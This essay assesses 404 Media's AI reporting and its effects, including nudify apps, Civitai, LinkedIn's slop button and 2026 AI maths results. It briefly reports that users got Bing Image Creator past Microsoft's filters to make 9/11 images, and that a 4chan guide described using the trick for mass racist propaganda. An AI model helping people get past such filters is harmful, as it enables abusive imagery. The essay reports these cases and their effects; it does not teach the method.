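In June, Meta sued a nudify-app developer in Hong Kong. By then, other reporters were also covering the story. Weatherbed's *Meta cracks down on nudify apps after being exposed* says the lawsuit came a week after a CBS News investigation also found hundreds of adverts for such apps. Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) mentions neither 404 Media nor CBS News. It says Meta sued because the developer kept getting round Meta's advertising checks after the company had removed the developer's adverts.

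404 Media therefore helped bring about Durbin's letter and was one of several sources of pressure before the lawsuit. The lawsuit addresses a somewhat different complaint. 404 Media had reported that Meta was running the adverts, whereas in court Meta accuses the app's maker of wronging it. Meta did announce changes to its own systems on the day of the lawsuit, including a tool to detect nudify adverts that contain no nudity.

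### Civitai's ban and the card companies

The founders' claim about Civitai is the easiest to overstate. 404 Media reported that Civitai and OctoML added safeguards after Maiberg's December 2023 investigation. But Civitai didn't ban models of real people until a year and a half later, in a week when it faced much more serious problems.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* covered an earlier round of restrictions at Civitai, which also stopped users from earning money on likenesses of real people. Those restrictions didn't satisfy the payment company. On 19 May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2025) explain in *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* that the act makes platforms set up a process for removing reported intimate images. Around the time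 of the signing, Civitai announced that it would lose card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

The ban followed on 22 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also mentioned the new American law and the European Union's AI Act, but not 404 Media. The company said it hoped to bring such models back one day with a way to verify consent.

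Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported these reasons but wrote that Civitai had been under pressure from payment companies "and 404 Media's reporting". The pressure from payment companies is well supported. The reporting may also have contributed, since a payment company might well have read his articles, but nobody has produced evidence that one did. A rival site, Tensor.Art, soon restricted porn and celebrity models, also because of pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* called these companies the "ultimate arbiter" of such material.

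Maiberg was right about the abuse on Civitai, whether or not his reporting contributed to the ban. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described a study of the requests that users posted on Civitai before the ban. More than half were for explicit material, and 86% of the requests for deepfakes involved LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image generator make things it wasn't trained to make. Maiberg had described people combining these files to make porn of real women.

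### LinkedIn's slop button

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn began letting users flag posts with the words "Seems like AI slop". 404 Media's *LinkedIn Introduces a 'Seems Like AI Slop' Button* presents this as "following" the outlet's reporting. 404 Media had covered data from Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI text and used to advertise on the site, as the article disclosed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that Pangram's software flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as entirely AI-generated.

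LinkedIn gave no credit to either company. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said slop was hard to define and that users' reports would help tune the feed. LinkedIn had been working on the problem since at least May, when Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* described its plans to limit generic AI posts and automated comments. The day after the button appeared, Snapchat announced that it would stop recommending fully AI-generated videos. Since several companies were taking similar steps, there is little reason to think one outlet's article was decisive.

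More interestingly, 404 Media may have influenced the button's name. Its founders take credit for "establishing and defining" AI slop as a genre, and they were surprised that LinkedIn used the term instead of something more neutral. They surely helped to spread it, although plenty of other writers were using it too. Over a million people had clicked the button by late August (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). That shows how many users recognised the complaint, but not how often they were right about a post.

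### Accurate stories and a lopsided picture

Replicating a story's findings is stronger evidence of its accuracy than a company's response or a lawsuit. Companies sometimes give in to a bad story because fighting it would be embarrassing, and lawsuits begin with unproven allegations. Senate staff and consumer groups ran the therapist story's test themselves, so the story would be just as solid if no senator had written to Meta. Cole's Nvidia documents were useful to lawyers and to a programmer who didn't object to the technology.

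These effects don't show that 404 Media's coverage of AI is balanced, because only bad news produces them. Senators would have no reason to write to a company whose chatbot truthfully said it had no licence. The founders' list also leaves out stories that changed nothing, so it can't show how often their reporting leads to change.

Success may even make the coverage more one-sided. In the anniversary post, the founders explain that a larger audience includes more potential sources, whose tips lead to more stories. The September 2024 tip about Crushmate, for example, came from a reader. Such tips help reporters find new nudify apps, but people rarely send investigative reporters tips about software that works.

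## What critics object to and how the founders answer

Few people have published criticism of 404 Media by name. The companies it investigates mostly dispute particular facts, as Civitai's chief executive did over adult images, or decline to comment. Readers complain more freely, but most of their complaints are known only through the founders, who choose which ones to answer. The page for 404 Media's 2023 podcast episode *Why We Cover AI the Way We Do* mentions "a lot of, let's say, feedback" on recent AI stories. The better-known attacks on sceptical AI journalism, from the columnist Casey Newton and the blog Techdirt, were aimed at others.

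The founders also answer comments on a show for paying subscribers. In one episode, Cox read out a comment from Tom, a self-described tech executive at an advertising conglomerate, about Cox's story on location data. So people from the industry do take part, but someone who thinks the site is unfair is unlikely to pay $10 a month to comment.

### SpongeBob in the cockpit

In early October 2023, Cole reported that Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's image generator, would produce pictures of SpongeBob and other cartoon characters flying planes at the twin towers. An obvious objection is that people could already make tasteless pictures, so another way to make them isn't news about the tool. Werdmuller (2023) remarked in a short post linking to the story, *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, that you could draw the same thing in Photoshop, but he suspected that "a few brands" might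 object to Microsoft hosting the tool.

Tim Sweeney, the founder and chief executive of Epic Games, also wrote in. 404 Media called his questions "specific" and used them as the starting point for a subscribers' episode, which it later released free as a holiday gift. But the episode's original description doesn't include his questions, and the page for the free version doesn't mention him.

Sweeney's other public remarks don't show what he wanted to know in 2023. PC Gamer's *Epic Games CEO says AI companies shouldn't be 'hoovering up everybody's art data'* also quotes his prediction that "everybody's gonna use AI in lots of ways". In January 2026, PC Gamer reported that he had criticised American lawmakers for trying to ban X and its chatbot, Grok, over sexual images of minors.

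Cole answered in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Cartoon Terrorism and Ticket Reseller Chaos* that she had "no problem" with people making such memes. She had made about 50 herself, and her desktop background was the Nintendo character Kirby in a cockpit with skyscrapers ahead. According to 404 Media's *SpongeBob, AI, and a Crisis Among Ticket Resellers*, the story's point was that these images "shouldn't be possible under Microsoft's own policies".

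This is a good answer to the Photoshop comparison. Someone drawing in Photoshop does the work, whereas Microsoft's system produced these pictures from a sentence, under rules Microsoft wrote. If those rules don't work, that is news about the product even if nobody minds the pictures. 404 Media also reported the opposite failure, in which Bing blocked requests for Julius Caesar but allowed Caligula, Nero and Genghis Khan. A reporter who only wanted to show that AI produces offensive material would have had little reason to run that story. Microsoft evidently saw a problem too. *Controversial creation* (Walia, 2023) reported on 6 October that the company had halted the twin towers prompts.

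The day after Cole's story, 404 Media reported that users of the message board 4chan were organising to make racist propaganda with Bing. They had a guide with instructions to generate images, add captions that looked like political campaigns, and post the results on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The guide's first image showed an Orthodox Jew flying a jet into the towers, apparently made with the trick Cole had described. People were using that trick before she wrote about it, so 4chan users may not have learned it from her. But the guide does show that ease matters, because people with no drawing skill could make such pictures in bulk.

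The SpongeBob pictures themselves did little damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public list of AI incidents, and its entry *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) classes the case as a hazard because nobody had reported direct harm.

Cole's headline, "Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11", also leaves out the people typing the requests, and she was one of them. Her 50 pictures are strong evidence that Microsoft's filter failed, but they aren't evidence of what people usually ask Bing to draw. The founders' reply is therefore adequate for a story about Microsoft's rules, but wouldn't be for a general claim about image generators.

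### Do the founders hate technology?

On the December 2024 podcast, Maiberg said the founders "have to keep explaining" themselves to people who think they hate technology. He didn't name these people, but their impression is understandable. After the November 2026 elections, 404 Media's *‘There Is One Fight’* (2026) called the result a "wholesale rejection" of Silicon Valley's worldview and "AI-powered kleptocracy".

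The charge is wrong about the founders' tastes. Cole plainly enjoyed making her Kirby pictures. In a 404 Media podcast episode released in July 2026, Maiberg discussed his current favourite video game, Marathon. In 2024, he complained that hardly anyone in the AI debate was asking "what is technology but good?" He found it a bummer that the loudest optimists were people like Marc Andreessen, an investor who had written a "techno-optimist manifesto".

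Cox asked Maiberg whether nobody took the hopeful position because the good uses didn't exist or because it wasn't worth their while. Maiberg thought it was a bit of both, since critics were reacting against Andreessen but there also wasn't "a ton of good examples". His whole defence is that 404 Media looks at what people do with AI, and most of what it sees is bad.

The founders' way of finding stories would turn up mostly bad examples of generative AI even if most uses were good. Koebler said on the same podcast that the business depends on "original scoops that you cannot find elsewhere", and Cox asked why anyone would pay them for a story available on another site. Companies usually announce good results to every reporter at once, which leaves no scoop, so a company with something to hide is a much more promising subject. Readers' tips also push the coverage toward bad examples.

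Bad uses are also easier to see. Maiberg based his verdict partly on AI image generators, and people post a lot of those images in public. Slop has to be public because its makers need clicks. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet leaves nothing for a reporter to find. Cox saw real ChatGPT prompts for his Project Lily story, but that was a rare exception.

None of this makes the individual stories wrong. Crime reporters find their stories in a similar way, and people don't take that as a sign of hostility to cities. But a crime reporter wouldn't normally conclude that most of what happens in a city is crime, and Maiberg's verdict on image generators comes close to that kind of generalization.

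A related complaint is that sceptical journalists make up their minds before they look into the facts. Techdirt's *Kotaku’s Pre-Judging AI In Gaming Coverage Is Getting Very Dumb* (2026) made this complaint about the games site Kotaku, not 404 Media. Kotaku's Zack Zwiezen looked at 16 games in an online demo festival and saw generative AI warnings for 10 of them. He found this depressing, although he knew almost nothing else about the games. Techdirt argued that judging every use of AI as bad before learning anything more is "not the job of a journalist". One commenter replied that a writer with good reasons for a negative view shouldn't have to pretend not to hold it.

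The commenter is right, as long as the writer gives the reasons. 404 Media's investigations generally give them, as in those on the TikTok supplement videos and the models that moved to Hugging Face. Techdirt's complaint would apply better to 404 Media's predictions, such as the headline that AI will not revolutionise Hollywood.

### Is AI fake, or real and dangerous?

Newton writes the technology newsletter Platformer and hosts the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork. In December 2024 he published a column, "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", which sorted commentators into those who think AI is "real and dangerous" and those who think it is "fake and sucks". Newton belonged to the first camp. His main target in the second was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models.

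One reply, Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, pointed out that Newton kept a file of stories about AI in use, adding one or two a week, and that the ones he cited were overwhelmingly positive. He therefore had 404 Media's selection problem in reverse, because anyone who saves success stories will soon have a lot of them.

Edward Ongweso Jr., who had worked with the founders at Motherboard, attacked the two categories themselves. On 404 Media's podcast, Maiberg called this the best rebuttal he had read. He summarised it as the argument that AI can fail to work and still be dangerous. For example, if an employer uses faulty software to filter job applications, the software is "fake" in that it can't judge the candidates, but people still lose jobs because of it.

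Ongweso also quoted the writer Ali Alkhatib, who describes AI as a political project that moves power away from individuals. Maiberg applied this to the same example, saying that if the filter discriminates, the employer can blame the AI instead of its own human resources department.

Ongweso was right that the categories overlap. But the example of a bad hiring filter does little to answer Newton's main point, that people were wrong to assume generative AI wouldn't change much. Even if everything Ongweso wrote about faulty systems is true, you still need to know how good the best ones are becoming.

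The founders were fairly mild about the column. Maiberg didn't think there was "anything terribly wrong" with it. Koebler objected that Newton had promised to discuss only generative AI and then listed older kinds of machine learning. Cole was more suspicious and saw a "real profit motive" in starting a controversy that gets people to share and subscribe to a newsletter. She had a point, although 404 Media also relies on subscriptions and writes headlines that people share.

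Maiberg described 404 Media's perspective as "kind of outside of the debate", because the founders report what people do with AI and seldom discuss what it means. Cox added that they don't say AI will never take off. This is a fair description of much of their reporting, since a fake nude harms the person in it whether or not AI ever becomes smarter than people.

But on the same recording, Maiberg called slop "the majority of the output" and said the result of the technology had "overwhelmingly" been slop. He was taking a position on what generative AI amounts to, which is what Newton and his critics were arguing about. The outlet has since moved further into the dispute. In March 2026, Cole hosted Bender and Hanna on 404 Media's podcast to discuss the "marketing ploys" of AI, and Koebler made his prediction about Hollywood the same month.

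### The 2024 verdict and the results of 2026

When Maiberg gave his verdict, Koebler was wondering whether AI's progress would slow. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, had just told a conference that the industry was nearly out of human-made data to train on.

Progress didn't slow down. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described the disproof as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In September, another OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. It proved that the equations for fluid flow can break down, or "develop a singularity", in finite time.

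In October, OpenAI released 372 results in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues priced very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days.

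These papers resemble slop in that a machine produced them cheaply and in bulk, but slop is defined by its low quality, and these results are good. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knew of no direct practical use for them but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some. He also quoted a group called the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the release and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done".

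The security results have more immediate uses. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only about 50 organisations access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed some of Anthropic's examples. The model had found thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It had also turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks.

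Maiberg's claim could still be true about volume, since a few hundred proofs and several thousand software flaws are very few compared with the AI pictures on Facebook. But "overwhelmingly slop" is now badly out of date as a summary of what the technology does. Even the sceptics' arguments have changed. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published in Marcus's newsletter after the May result, stressed the model's persistence with approaches that people might dismiss. It also acknowledged that the model had done this through step-by-step reasoning, without the elaborate supporting software that most earlier efforts had needed.

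It is harder to say how much of this 404 Media has reported. None of its headlines from 26 November to 2 December 2026 are about AI in mathematics, AI finding software flaws, or the dangers of more advanced AI. But that is one week, and the other two archive pages in the headline count date from before these results, so the headlines don't show that the site ignored the subject.

The coverage rule gives the founders a reason to pass over a proof, because few readers will ever use one or be harmed by it. That isn't a very good reason, because the site regularly reports discoveries by human scientists that few readers will use either, such as the "mysterious lost human species" in its headline of 28 November.

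The mathematics also raises questions that the founders already ask. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the Navier–Stokes announcement had led to a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The question was whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for work they haven't published yet. Koebler said in 2024 that he wanted to know where AI companies get their data, which is what this dispute is about. A reporter would also find it hard to cover the dispute properly without explaining what the model had achieved.

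### Harm that hasn't happened yet

At the start of the December 2024 recording, Koebler joked that if "the singularity," the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, arrived in the next week, the episode wouldn't cover it. "We're gonna pretend we don't see that," Cole replied. The founders were serious, though, about their choice to concentrate on present harm.

That was a reasonable choice for a newsroom of four, and there are reasons to distrust the warnings. Disconnect argued that belief in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, leads to the kind of regulation that AI companies want. Newton accepts part of this. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he called the companies "flawed messengers" because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to write their own rules. Newton also has a conflict of interest because his fiancé works at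 Anthropic, which he disclosed at the top of the column.

But not all the warnings come from companies. Newton's column was about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X in September 2026, and the post got 159 million views. A resignation doesn't prove that a danger is real, but it is an event that a reporter can investigate without making a forecast. Disconnect's confident claim in 2024 that human-level AI was "little more than a sci-fi dream" also looks much less plausible now.

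Reporting visible harm works well for nudify apps, because the same abuse keeps happening and a story about one victim may help protect the next. It works less well when the first case could be a disaster. With Mythos, Anthropic made the important decisions about who should get the model and who should check it before there were any victims to interview.
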